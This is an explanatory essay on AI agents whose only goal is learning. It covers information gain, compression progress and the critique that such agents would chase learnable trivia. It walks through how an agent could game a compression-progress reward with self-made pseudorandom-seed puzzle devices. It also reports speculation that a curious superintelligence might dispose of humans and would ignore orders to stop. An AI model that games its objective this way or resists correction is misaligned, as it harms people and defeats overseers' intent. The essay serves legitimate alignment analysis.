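# Learnable trivia and the AI that seeks only knowledge

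## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A knowledge-maximizing agent is an AI whose only final goal is to learn as much as possible, by some formal measure of learning. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than instrumentally, for what it leads to. Nearly any capable system will pursue knowledge instrumentally. A robot that delivers parcels, for example, has to find out where the doors are. A knowledge-maximizing agent may gather energy or build telescopes, but only in order to learn.

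Researchers have studied agents of this kind since about 1990, mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. They wanted systems that would explore even where outside rewards are rare. The idea reached a wide audience as a safety proposal in July 2023, when Elon Musk, presenting his new company xAI, said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). Critics doubt that such an agent would study what people find worth knowing. Their most specific worry is that an agent can earn credit for learning facts that nobody has any reason to care about.

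### Learning for its own sake

People often investigate things because they feel curious, but an agent can investigate without that feeling. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website as part of the supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an agent that estimates how useful a piece of information is likely to be, a quantity known as the value of information, and investigates when the estimate justifies the effort. Such an agent digs up an odd patch of ground if digging is easy and the chance of a find is good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most very capable AIs would work this way, partly because the calculation wastes no effort on "useless puzzle games". A knowledge-maximizing agent has no such reason to avoid a puzzle game if playing teaches it something, because knowledge is all it wants.

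Laurent Orseau gave the idea a general mathematical form in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), describing an agent with no teacher and no outside reward, whose goal is to explore its world completely. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran small agents of this type in a grid maze in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017). One tile gave points at random, and an agent seeking points would do best to find that tile and stay on it. The agent seeking only information came across the tile early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. Even then it kept gaining information by revising its estimates for tiles it had already visited.

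Human curiosity is more selective. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of a child who loves dinosaur facts but finds his history homework dull. He wants to know about dinosaurs for no further purpose, so his interest counts as final, but it covers only some truths. The formal measures of learning that researchers use have no built-in preference for some subjects over others.

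### Two measures of learning

Information gain is how far an observation shifts an agent's beliefs about which hypothesis is true, measured in bits. For example, an agent might think a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. If the first toss comes up tails, the agent knows the coin is fair and has gained exactly one bit. If it comes up heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from one half to two thirds, and the agent gains only about 0.08 bits.

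Aslanides and his co-authors compute the gain as a drop in uncertainty:

gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after), where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p runs over the probabilities that the agent gives its hypotheses. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) uses a slightly different formula, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. The two formulas agree on average but can differ on a single observation, because evidence sometimes shifts an agent's beliefs and leaves it less certain.

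Compression progress is the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a shorter description of what it has already observed. The standard example, from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), is Newton and falling apples. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an agent has stored a thousand measurements of falling apples at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in all. It then discovers the law of gravity. A program stating the law takes 500 bits, and the small deviations the law doesn't explain take 5 bits per apple, so the same record now fits into 5,500 bits. The agent's reward for the discovery is the 14,500 bits it has saved.

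Compression progress makes sense only for a bounded agent, one with limited computing power, which can learn by working out what follows from what it knows. An ideal agent, a theoretical one with unlimited computing power, already knows every consequence of its beliefs and would have no old data left to compress. It could still gain information by looking at something new. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out other differences (for example, information gain usually doesn't count the length of the agent's own model), but they treat the two measures as closely related and expect their results about one to largely carry over to the other.

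### Why static no longer traps the agent

The simplest way to make an artificial agent curious is to reward it for being surprised. The agent predicts what it will see next, and the worse the prediction, the higher the reward. This works as long as bad predictions mean there is something left to learn. It fails on noise, meaning outcomes that stay unpredictable however much the agent learns. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will keep failing, so it will keep watching the leaves. This is usually called the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random static.

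*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that even an agent with a perfect model of the world would earn a steady reward from a random source, equal on average to the randomness of the source, and would therefore look for the most random thing it could find. The researchers recreated the thought experiment by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. *AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis behind the maze experiments of Aslanides and his co-authors, describes a similar trap, a tile next to the agent's starting point that gave off random signals. Two agents rewarded for improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile incessantly, while the agent that sought information gain ignored it.

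Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, each toss still carries one bit of surprise, because the agent cannot predict how it will land. But the result no longer changes the agent's beliefs, so the information gain is zero. *Novelty or Surprise?* makes the same point with two hypotheses that both give an observation a very low probability. The observation is very surprising but does not help tell the hypotheses apart. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, showed that an agent maximizing information gain does not count noise as information. Compression progress has the same property. Schmidhuber compares an agent in a permanently dark room with an agent in front of white noise. The first has nothing left to compress and the second cannot compress what it sees, so both should get bored and leave.

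Rewarding an agent for learning works less well in practice than in theory. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a test on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some with fixed pictures that an agent could learn and some with pictures that changed at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for prediction error had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable cells, about the same as the unavoidable error of 7.07 on the random ones. An agent rewarded for learning progress, a measure closely related to information gain, avoided getting stuck on the random cells and brought the error down to 2.94. But an agent that moved at random did better still, with 2.35. The result shows how hard it is to estimate learning while learning, but it doesn't undermine the principle that an agent that measures its learning accurately has nothing to gain from noise.

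### Facts that can be learned and do not matter

Static was an easy case because nobody can learn anything from it. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a form of curiosity that could not be distracted by a television flipping at random among a few preset pictures, but that might keep an agent forever in front of a television with an endless supply of new ones. If each of those pictures has some pattern to find, the agent is no longer making a mistake by its own standard, because it really is learning.

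Learnable trivia are facts the agent can learn and be scored for, but which explain little else and which people have no reason to care about. Herrmann and Schmidhuber offer a way to make "explain little else" precise. When an agent meets something new, it may find pure randomness, a pattern confined to the new thing, or a pattern that also shortens the description of what it already knew. The law of gravity is of the third kind, because it covers both apples and planets. Trivia are of the second kind, because learning them saves some bits on the new object but leaves the rest of the agent's knowledge unchanged. However, the score is a number of bits, so enough trivia can score as high as one law.

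Such facts are easy to produce, for example by running random programs. One such program, Rule 110, works on a row of black and white cells. A fixed table with eight entries determines each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. In principle Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and it produces an enormous variety of patterns from different starting rows. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use it and two other minimal systems to test whether past compression progress predicts further progress. These systems are well suited to that test, but an agent could spend all its time running one arbitrary program after another and working out the regularities in the output.

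Generated worlds are another source of learnable trivia. Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, makes a new landscape of 64 by 64 squares for every round. An agent can learn where the trees stand in one round, then start again with a new landscape in the next. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used Crafter to study the danger that learning progress draws an agent into pointless tasks. They combined 15 tasks that they considered interesting with 90 that they considered boring, such as collecting two pieces of wood, or three, and so on up to ten, and 1,023 that were extremely difficult. Their general complaint does not depend on these labels. They argue that even after everything the agent cannot learn is filtered out, "countless learnable yet uninteresting tasks remain". They imagine a household agent that rearranges the silverware in slightly new ways indefinitely.

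The agent can also make its own learnable trivia through self-posed puzzles, which are problems it creates, or has a device create, so that it can gain by solving them or being shown the answers. A bounded agent could pick a sixty-digit number at random, work out its factors, and pick another. It could also build a machine that scrambles a simple message and later reveals the key. Neither requires a laboratory accident or an unusual design. Herrmann and Schmidhuber hope for systems that run without human filtering and alternate between learning from problems and inventing new ones.

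### The argument in six premises

The worry about trivia becomes easier to examine when its parts stand separately.

1. The goal counts bits, whatever they are about.
2. Learnable facts do not run out.
3. Arbitrary facts cost less per bit than the facts people care about.
4. A capable agent finds the cheapest source of bits and takes it.
5. The agent does not need living people for this.
6. The knowledge that results is worth little.

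Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. The formula for information gain contains only the agent's probabilities, so the importance of a subject doesn't affect the result. But what counts as a bit does depend on the agent's starting hypotheses and its prior, the probabilities it gives them before seeing any evidence. Aslanides and his co-authors found this in their maze. When the agent was unsure only about where the reward tile was, it stopped learning once it found the tile and then wandered at random. When it was also unsure about the layout, it had reason to visit every tile. The first agent is also a small counterexample to premise 2, though a maze with one unknown is much simpler than a universe, where the answer depends on formal limits to total information.

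Premise 3 is about the resources needed to gain knowledge, and it is the least obvious of the six. A new result in particle physics may require a collider, while a new result about a random program takes a moment of computing. But a deep law provides knowledge about every observation it covers, as in the apple example. If premise 3 is false, an agent could accept that all trivia is learnable and still prefer physics.

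Premise 4 follows from what it means to maximize with limited resources, and Schmidhuber's own design includes it, since his agent drops a subject when it takes more effort to compress than something else would. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "curiosity-superstimulus", something people would find very boring that scores higher than anything they would find interesting. His example is random noise, but information gain and compression progress both exclude noise. His suspicion holds only if premises 2 and 3 are right that trivia can take the place of noise.

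Alexander also states premise 5 most plainly. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all living humans, dispose of them as inconvenient, run simulations until it had learned the general principles of intelligent life, and then move on to other subjects. He says this half as a joke and does not derive it from a formal model. To answer him, a defender of the agent has to show that people would remain worth studying, that copies or simulations would not do as well, and that being studied would not harm people.

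Premises 1 to 5 together support the prediction that a powerful knowledge-maximizing agent would use its resources on learnable trivia and would have no lasting reason to keep people alive. The prediction is conditional, since none of the premises implies that anyone will build such an agent. Premise 6 is a value judgment, which no observation of the agent's behaviour could settle. Someone who thinks all knowledge is good in itself might accept the prediction and regret the loss of the people but still deny that the knowledge was worthless, while someone who is sure that trivia are worthless might expect the agent to do physics instead.

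There are three main positions in the debate. Yudkowsky has long argued that the agent would fill the future with trivia, much of it of its own making, and that this would be a terrible waste. The second position, which Schmidhuber holds in a scientific form and Musk in a popular one, is that a drive to learn leads to science and art, and that a curious AI would protect humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", as Musk put it in remarks quoted by Astral Codex Ten. The third, represented by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the goal in premise 1 with weighted curiosity, a learning goal that weights each discovery by a judgment of how interesting its subject is.

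## The case that the agent would manufacture puzzles

Yudkowsky's argument began as a question from the audience. On 3 October 2009 Schmidhuber spoke at the Singularity Summit about compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, science, art and humour. The summit was hosted by the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. According to The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, Schmidhuber gave the example of caricaturists, who capture a famous face in a few lines, and claimed that one artist could draw President Obama in five.

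In the question period, Yudkowsky agreed that science lets an agent compress its observations. He then proposed a machine that would do far better by the same measure, by encrypting streams of 1s and 0s with a secret key and later revealing the key. He retold the exchange in a talk, published in transcript as MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016). Before the reveal, the agent has a long, random-looking record that it cannot shorten. Afterwards it can decrypt the record, find only 1s, and replace it with a brief note giving the key and the number of 1s. The agent has made enormous compression progress but has learned only one random number about the world.

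The detailed accounts of this exchange come from Yudkowsky's side. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on a reference site he contributed to heavily, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the "best and most moral" goal for an AI. The New Atlantis account describes a theory of how human minds work, mentions no moral recommendation, and ends before the questions. But the objection applies to any agent whose final goal is compression progress, regardless of what Schmidhuber recommended that day.

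Arbital treats the exchange as an instance of a general mistake. Call the goal that the programmers write down U, and what they actually care about V. The programmers go through the options they can think of, see that doing art and science scores best on U and also does well on V, and conclude that an agent maximizing U will do art and science. The agent, however, chooses from a larger set of options, and that set may contain one for which

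U(build devices that encrypt and reveal) > U(do art and science)

while V is far lower. Arbital suggests that people overlook such options because they search for ways of achieving U that they would themselves like.

Testing might not expose the mistake. A weak curious agent in a laboratory can study only what researchers put in front of it, so it may look like a promising scientist. It can't build its own puzzle machines until it has hardware and some freedom to use it. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky makes the same point about an AI that wants smiles. At first it can produce smiles only by making people happy, but later it becomes capable enough to think of using drugs.

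### Asking how to get more of X

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025 in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It. Instead of encryption, they describe devices that produce complicated observations from a simple starting number and then reveal the number. They concede that science and art serve a drive for simple explanations much better than static does, and that keeping humans and paying them to do science and art would work. But they argue that other ways work better, and claim that the devices could supply simple explanations thousands or millions of times faster than people, though they give no calculation.

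They think Schmidhuber noticed that science and art partly satisfy a drive for simplicity, and looked no further. They advise asking, for any goal X, how one would get even more X with as few resources as possible if one wanted nothing else. A person would probably find the puzzle devices hollow. But such a feeling could change the agent's choice only if it had some weight in the agent's goal, and it has none in a goal of finding simple explanations.

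Yudkowsky and Soares say this exercise can often show what a superintelligence would not do. They don't claim that it predicts what one would do, since a superintelligence might find something better still. If a human can think of a more efficient source of X than a world of contented people, an AI that wants only X will not choose that world. So the encrypting machine has to satisfy Schmidhuber's goal better than art and science do, but it doesn't have to be the best possible option. An even better option would save the humans only if it happened to require them.

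If Anyone Builds It cites evidence from biology that optimization without human tastes finds solutions people wouldn't choose. Some biologists once hoped that predators would evolve restraint, so as not to exhaust their prey. In the late 1970s Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with low population growth. None of the beetles evolved to eat less. Some became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae. The experiment supports the general point that a selection process can satisfy a criterion in ways its designers would find horrible. It doesn't show whether puzzles would outscore physics, which depends on how the score works.

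### Rayhawk's version, step by step

Also in 2009, Steve Rayhawk told Moshe Looks, a researcher at Google, about a very similar device. Looks set out the details in two pages in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). He was addressing Schmidhuber's claim that compression progress explains human taste. If it did, the device should delight people, though most would find it very dull. But an AI with compression progress as its goal should want such a device.

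The device contains a pseudorandom generator. This is a short program that turns a small secret number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random to anyone without the seed. Suppose the seed is n bits long and the output is twice as long.

1. The device picks an n-bit seed at random and keeps it hidden.
2. The generator turns the seed into 2n bits of output, which the agent observes.
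3. The agent can find no pattern in the output, so it stores all 2n bits.
4. The device reveals the seed.
5. The agent deletes the output and stores the seed together with the generator's program. This takes n + c bits, where c is the length of the program and is the same for every seed.
6. The agent has saved 2n − (n + c) = n − c bits, which is close to n when n is large.

If the output is L bits long, the saving is L − n − c bits, so the agent can increase the saving just by leaving the generator running.

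For example, suppose the generator's program takes 10,000 bits, the seed takes 256 bits, a common size for cryptographic keys, and the output is a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. After the reveal, the agent needs only 10,256 bits to reproduce the whole gigabyte, saving 7,999,989,744. In the made-up example of the thousand falling apples, the law of gravity saved 14,500 bits, so one seed saves more than half a million times as much. An ordinary computer can produce a gigabyte of pseudorandom output in about a second. The next device will save slightly more, because the agent already has the generator's program.

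Yudkowsky's encrypted 1s work the same way. A common encryption method combines each bit of a message with one bit from a pseudorandom generator, whose seed is the key. If the message is all 1s, the result is the generator's output with every bit flipped.

It may seem odd that the agent profits at all, since each round leaves it with 256 more bits to store than before. The explanation is in how the score compares two moments. Looks writes the progress between time t and time t + 1 as

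C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h)

where h is everything the agent has observed up to time t + 1, p(t) is the compression program it had at time t, and C is the cost in bits of encoding h with that program. Both terms contain the same observations. The agent loses nothing when a gigabyte of apparent noise arrives, and it gains when the gigabyte shrinks. A score that charged for new data would remove the profit, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop observing anything, because an empty record is the shortest of all.

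### When the trick pays

Looks points out that the result depends on how the agent counts running time and on which descriptions it can find. If only length matters, a short program that takes a trillion years to finish counts as a good description, even though it is useless to an agent that needs the data back.

Suppose first that running time doesn't matter. The agent knows how the generator works, so it can describe the output without the seed. It stores the opening of the sequence, about as long as the seed, with an instruction to try every possible seed until one produces that opening and then print the rest. This description takes about n bits plus a constant, the same as one that uses the seed. The trick therefore fails, because revealing the seed doesn't shorten the description.

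Now suppose that running time has a logarithmic cost. In the version that Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, the cost of a description is its length plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run:

cost = length + log₂(steps)

Every doubling of the running time adds one bit. This rule is lenient, because a search through all 2ⁿ seeds adds only about n bits. Looks calculates that under such a rule the agent would gain at most about log n bits from learning the seed.

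That figure is right for extremely long outputs, of around 2ⁿ bits. Printing that much output takes 2ⁿ steps, which adds n bits even for an agent that has the seed, so the search adds few extra bits. With shorter outputs, the seed saves more bits. For the gigabyte, the search description takes 256 bits for the stored opening and about 264 for the running time, or 520 in total. The description with the seed takes 256 bits for the seed and 33 for the running time, or 289. The agent gains 231 bits, while log n is only 8. The gain would fall to 8 bits only if the output were about 10⁷⁷ bits long.

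A logarithmic penalty still removes nearly all of the gain from the gigabyte. At 231 bits per seed, the agent would need 63 devices to match the law of gravity in the apple example. But it would no longer have any reason to make the outputs so long. A 512-bit sequence yields about 255 bits under the same rule, and a computer can generate a great many of those in a second. Each puzzle would therefore be worth much less, but puzzles would not become a bad source of progress.

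The last case is a bounded agent that cannot carry out the search. Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, reports the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that one kilogram of matter, used as the best possible computer, could perform at most 10⁵¹ operations per second. At one operation per seed, such a computer would take more than a hundred million times the age of the universe to try 2²⁵⁶ seeds. The agent therefore has to store the full 8 billion bits until it receives the seed.

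The table gives the costs for the gigabyte in each case, leaving out the generator's own program.

| How the agent treats running time | Cost before the reveal | Cost after the reveal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | about 256 bits | about 256 bits | about 0 |
| One bit for every doubling | about 520 bits | about 289 bits | about 231 bits |
| The search is impossible | 8 billion bits | about 256 bits | about 8 billion bits |

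Schmidhuber designed his goal for agents in the last row, and the abstract of *Driven by Compression Progress* describes a "computationally limited" observer. Looks points out that the trick fails for agents that can search every seed, but that the principle is meant for agents that cannot. As a remedy, he suggests weighting the data by importance.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily move an agent out of the last row, because the agent can lengthen the seed. By Lloyd's figures, the visible universe could have performed about 10¹²² operations since the Big Bang, or roughly 2⁴⁰⁶, so Omohundro concludes that it could not search through all combinations of 500 bits. Quantum computers can search in about the square root of the usual number of steps, but a 1,024-bit seed would be too long for them too, and it would take up a tiny fraction of a gigabyte. Omohundro welcomes the limit because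 it could help people build infrastructure that still constrains a superintelligence. The same limit would keep the agent from solving its own puzzles by trying every seed.

This assumes that the generator has no weakness that allows a shortcut. Cryptographers rely on generators with no known shortcut, but they have not proved that any generator lacks one. If a superintelligence could break all of them, revealed seeds would lose most of their value, and the agent would have to find another kind of puzzle.

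### Whether the agent must hide the seed from itself

A puzzle is worthless to an agent that already knows the answer. If the agent chose the seed itself, it could predict the entire gigabyte and would have nothing left to compress. The agent might then seem to have to deceive itself, for example by erasing its memory of the seed, but Schmidhuber's design appears to rule this out. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes agents that store every observation and treat the data as "holy".

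However, the agent doesn't need to forget anything. In Arbital's version, objects outside the agent generate the secrets internally. A sealed box could produce a number from radioactive decay and open after an hour. The agent would know the box's whole design and when it would open, but not the number inside. It can plan to be ignorant for an hour without deceiving itself, much as someone might buy a crossword book with the solutions at the back.

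The agent would also know all along that the output has a short description. Knowing this doesn't remove the reward, because a bounded agent gets credit only for descriptions it has and can use. Similarly, a mathematician can know that a theorem has a one-page proof without being able to write it.

A defender might reply that the goal should count only what the agent works out for itself, not answers it receives. The agent could then use shorter seeds. A seed of 40 bits has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an ordinary computer to search, and finding the right one still lets the agent compress a gigabyte of apparent noise to a few thousand bits. The agent can make each puzzle as hard as it likes by choosing the seed's length. MIRI and Arbital both warn of this pattern, which they call the nearest unblocked strategy. When designers forbid one unwanted solution, an agent with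 the same goal tends to move to the closest solution that the rule still allows.

With the device, the agent makes real observations and finds a real and much shorter description of them, which is exactly what the goal rewards. The agent isn't cheating like a student who breaks into the school's computer and changes a grade, because it has not touched its score.

### Whether Schmidhuber's newer theory avoids the problem

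Herrmann and Schmidhuber have since developed a theory of how an agent can tell in advance where progress is likely. They measure an object by the shortest program that can produce it within a given number of steps, and ask whether that length will keep falling as the agent is allowed more steps. On this measure, the gigabyte of output is simple from the beginning, because a short, fast program containing the seed exists whether or not the agent has found it. An agent scored on the best program that exists would therefore earn nothing when the seed appeared.

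But a real agent can only score itself on programs it has found. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated system will stay close to the theoretical best. That may be reasonable for ordinary data, but pseudorandom output is an exception. The shortest program that generates it takes about ten thousand bits, while the best one the agent has takes 8 billion bits until someone gives it the seed.

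Herrmann and Schmidhuber's main result suggests another way to avoid the problem. For two standard ways of assigning probabilities to objects, they prove that the chance of further compression falls exponentially with the effort spent since the last success. An agent that considered only that effort would soon give up on a sealed gigabyte, as it would on static. However, the result applies to objects drawn at random, and the agent built this one. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that a more mature system would also use what it knows about an object's content. An agent that knows when the box will open has no reason to give up after an hour without progress.

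In *Position*, an earlier preprint, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) come closer to the problem of manufactured puzzles. They warn that artificial data may lack the depth of natural objects such as living things or the weather, where each discovery leads to new questions. A system that learns from shallow artificial data may make some quick progress and then find nothing more, reaching "a regime of diminishing returns". A box with a seed in it is about as shallow as an object can be, since it allows one great discovery and no others.

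That is a good reason for an engineer who wants a more capable system to avoid such data. But an agent that wants compression progress itself would treat it only as a reason to open another box, since it can make no more progress on the first box after the reveal and can make just as much on the second. To make the agent avoid the boxes, the goal would have to reward depth directly, for instance by giving less credit for a pattern unrelated to anything else.

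### Dull inputs for other definitions

Compression progress is only one formal definition of curiosity. Alexander suspected in Astral Codex Ten that something dull would best satisfy most such definitions, and the ones researchers have tried provide some support. Static is the best input for an agent that seeks surprise, and a revealed seed is an extremely good input for a bounded agent that seeks compression progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss a third kind of agent, which tries to see everything equally often. It ends up visiting every situation it can reach at the same rate and stops learning.

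Alexander gives two more examples in which the dull outcome is a lack of things to study. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might destroy the solar system, because it could then be certain it knew every fact about what remained. An AI curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, since new people would complicate what it was trying to understand.

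Information gain is a harder case. An ideal agent that watched the generator's output would identify the seed after the first few hundred bits, because it could check every possible seed instantly. It would gain about 256 bits and learn nothing from the rest of the gigabyte or from the reveal. Long outputs would therefore be pointless for it, but it could still gain 256 bits from each new box.

A defender could remove even this gain by leaving the seeds out of the agent's hypotheses, so that it treated them as noise, like the tosses of a fair coin. The agent would then need some principle for deciding which unknown numbers are facts about the world. The number in the box is arbitrary, but so are a mountain's height and much of a beetle's DNA sequence. If the agent ignores everything arbitrary, it will miss a good deal of geology and biology. If it ignores only what people find dull, its goal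 is no longer pure information gain.

Alexander offers his idea as a guess, and nobody has proved it. The examples are also a biased sample, because critics went looking for definitions that fail. But the guess is worth taking seriously because a formula for curiosity refers to only a few properties of what the agent observes, such as how surprising or compressible it is. The things that interest people have those properties to some degree, along with many others, and an agent that pushes the few to an extreme has no reason to preserve the rest. Arbital compares hoping that a simple goal will lead to what people value with hoping that a 1,000-byte program could approximately reproduce the text of *Hamlet*.

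## The case that curiosity leads to science, art and the protection of life

The puzzle device is an objection to a theory that explains a good deal of human behaviour. Schmidhuber argues that a single drive, the search for shorter descriptions, is behind physics, painting, music and jokes. If he is right, we might expect an AI with the same drive to do physics and make art too. His forecasts about how such an AI would treat people are separate claims, which he qualifies heavily.

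### How the drive works

The agent in *Driven by Compression Progress* has two main parts. A compressor looks for shorter ways to store everything the agent has observed, and a controller decides what the agent does next. Whenever the compressor improves, the controller receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved on the agent's whole history, which Looks writes as C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h). A purely curious agent gets no other reward, and it tries to maximize the expected sum of these rewards over the rest of its life.

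Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to define beauty and interest. Among comparable things, the most beautiful to an observer is the one that observer can describe in the fewest bits. A thing is interesting only while its description is still getting shorter. For example, a listener might need 1,000 bits to store a tune after one hearing, 600 after two and 590 after three. The tune becomes more beautiful each time, but the second hearing saves 400 bits and the third only 10, so the tune is now much less interesting and the listener should move on to something else.

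This is why the agent leaves alone both what it knows fully and what it cannot learn. A song just heard ten times in a row is too predictable, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary. The best choice is a song that contains a new pattern but is familiar enough for the listener to find it quickly. Schmidhuber thinks the right mix of strangeness and familiarity depends on what the listener already knows. He points out that people who have studied Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than people who haven't.

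Whether something is learnable also depends on the learner. The digits of pi look random to an agent that only counts how often each digit follows another, so that agent should get bored with them. But a short program produces all of them, and an agent that searches for programs could find it.

### Science, art and jokes as one activity

Physics fits the theory best. In a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Juergen Schmidhuber describes the history of science as a history of compression progress. Kepler noticed that the recorded positions of the planets lie more or less on ellipses, which made it unnecessary to store each position separately. Newton described the motion of planets and falling stones with the same law. Einstein's general relativity then accounted for small deviations that Newton's law had left unexplained.

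Art works in a similar way, according to *Driven by Compression Progress*. An artist combines familiar things that turn out to share something, so the observer can describe them together in fewer bits than separately. Comedians do the same with familiar ideas. The main difference from science is that a scientist states the new regularity explicitly, while someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say which memories have become simpler. Schmidhuber also includes physical skills. When he learned to juggle three balls as an adult, he saw in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved. Later, his small daughter grinned in the same way when she first managed to stand.

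These examples make the theory attractive, but they are mostly anecdotes, as Schmidhuber acknowledges. He proposes experiments in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding it felt, to test whether the pleasure is greatest when their predictions improve fastest. He also cites a 2005 experiment by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, in which a measure of information gain explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. That experiment provides evidence about where people look, but it does not show why they make art.

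Another difficulty is that Schmidhuber's theory could be entirely right about human curiosity and still be a poor guide to an AI that has no other motive. He deliberately leaves out other sources of pleasure, such as a hot bath on a cold day, a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, or the praise and money that many artists want. He also says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that evolution weeded out people who were too curious. Human scientists therefore have many needs besides curiosity, which may be part of the reason they study medicine instead of spending their lives opening sealed boxes.

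### What Schmidhuber expects for people

Schmidhuber has made much the same forecast for years. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs would be "super interested in us" and in their own origins as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he predicted that future AI scientists would want to know how they had emerged from a civilisation of biological individuals. He repeated the forecast in January 2025, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025). According to the episode description on VoiceRank, he argued that superintelligent AI scientists would be "motivated to protect life rather than harm it". getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025), a summary of the same interview, attributes the AIs' fascination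 to the rich and only partly understood data that living things provide.

Under the theory, a purely curious agent has some reason to protect life while it still expects to learn enough from it. A living thing contains regularities that the agent has not found yet, and each is a possible reward. If the agent burned down a rainforest before studying it, it would lose those rewards permanently, because it can store only what it has observed.

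But the same theory implies that the protection is temporary. An AI's interest in a subject depends on how fast its description of that subject is shrinking, and ends when the shrinking stops. Schmidhuber accepts this, and told the podcast that once the AIs understand life, "they lose interest" and find others of their own kind more informative. Their interest could end sooner, because his agent also drops a subject when it could make progress elsewhere with less effort. People would keep producing new books and quarrels, but these would have to compete for the AIs' interest with every other source of information.

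Schmidhuber's case for safety then shifts from curiosity to the "protection through lack of interest" that he expects. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most beings care mainly about those similar to themselves, so superintelligent AIs will care much more about one another than about frogs, humans or ants. People are smarter than ants but have not set out to kill them, and there are still a great many ants. He also argues that AIs that want energy and materials will go into space, because the rest of the solar system receives about two billion times as much sunlight as the Earth does.

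Indifference is a weak form of protection. When The Hindu asked Schmidhuber whether humans could go extinct like the Neanderthals, he said no, but acknowledged that people had accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew existed. The argument about sunlight shows that the Earth is a tiny part of what AIs could use, but not that they would leave it alone, especially at the beginning, when their factories would still be here. In the same interview, he gave an example of how children learn values: parents punish them for burning ants with a lens. The example also suggests that curiosity alone doesn't protect the ants.

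Schmidhuber also does not claim that choosing the right goal would guarantee a good outcome. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, from about 2011, he writes that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He predicts that once a practical recipe for self-improving AI is public, users will give such AIs many different goals, and competition for physical resources will decide which goals spread. The survivors will then decide which values count as good. On this view, even if curious AIs were gentle, they would have to survive alongside AIs that were not.

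Schmidhuber also expects people to have little influence in the long term. Chartable's *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a description of a 2023 interview, says he sees humankind as a possible stepping stone to spacefaring machines that may have little interest in it. He expects commercial incentives to favour useful AI, because companies have to sell things people want. But he says in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* that anyone who stays human "will not be a major decision maker". He welcomes the spread of intelligence through the universe, so he can be optimistic about the future without expecting humans to run it.

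### Musk's version

In the 2023 remarks that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Musk says that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity", because humanity is more interesting than its absence. He likewise calls Earth vastly more interesting than Mars. He describes building such an AI as the best plan he can come up with.

He also argues that programming morality into an AI would be worse, because someone has to decide whose morality to use. He fears, too, that a system with a precise definition of good behaviour could flip into the opposite, known as the Waluigi effect after the villainous double of a video-game character. Curiosity might seem to avoid both problems, since people with very different moral views can agree that an AI should find out what is true.

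Alexander sympathises with the first of these concerns but thinks the plan doesn't avoid it, because Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal for everyone and could not reverse the choice. If an AI that followed orders began experimenting on people, its owner could tell it to stop, but a maximally curious AI would have no reason to obey. Alexander saw little evidence for the Waluigi effect in 2023. If it were real, he adds, a curious AI could also flip into one that preferred moon rocks to cities.

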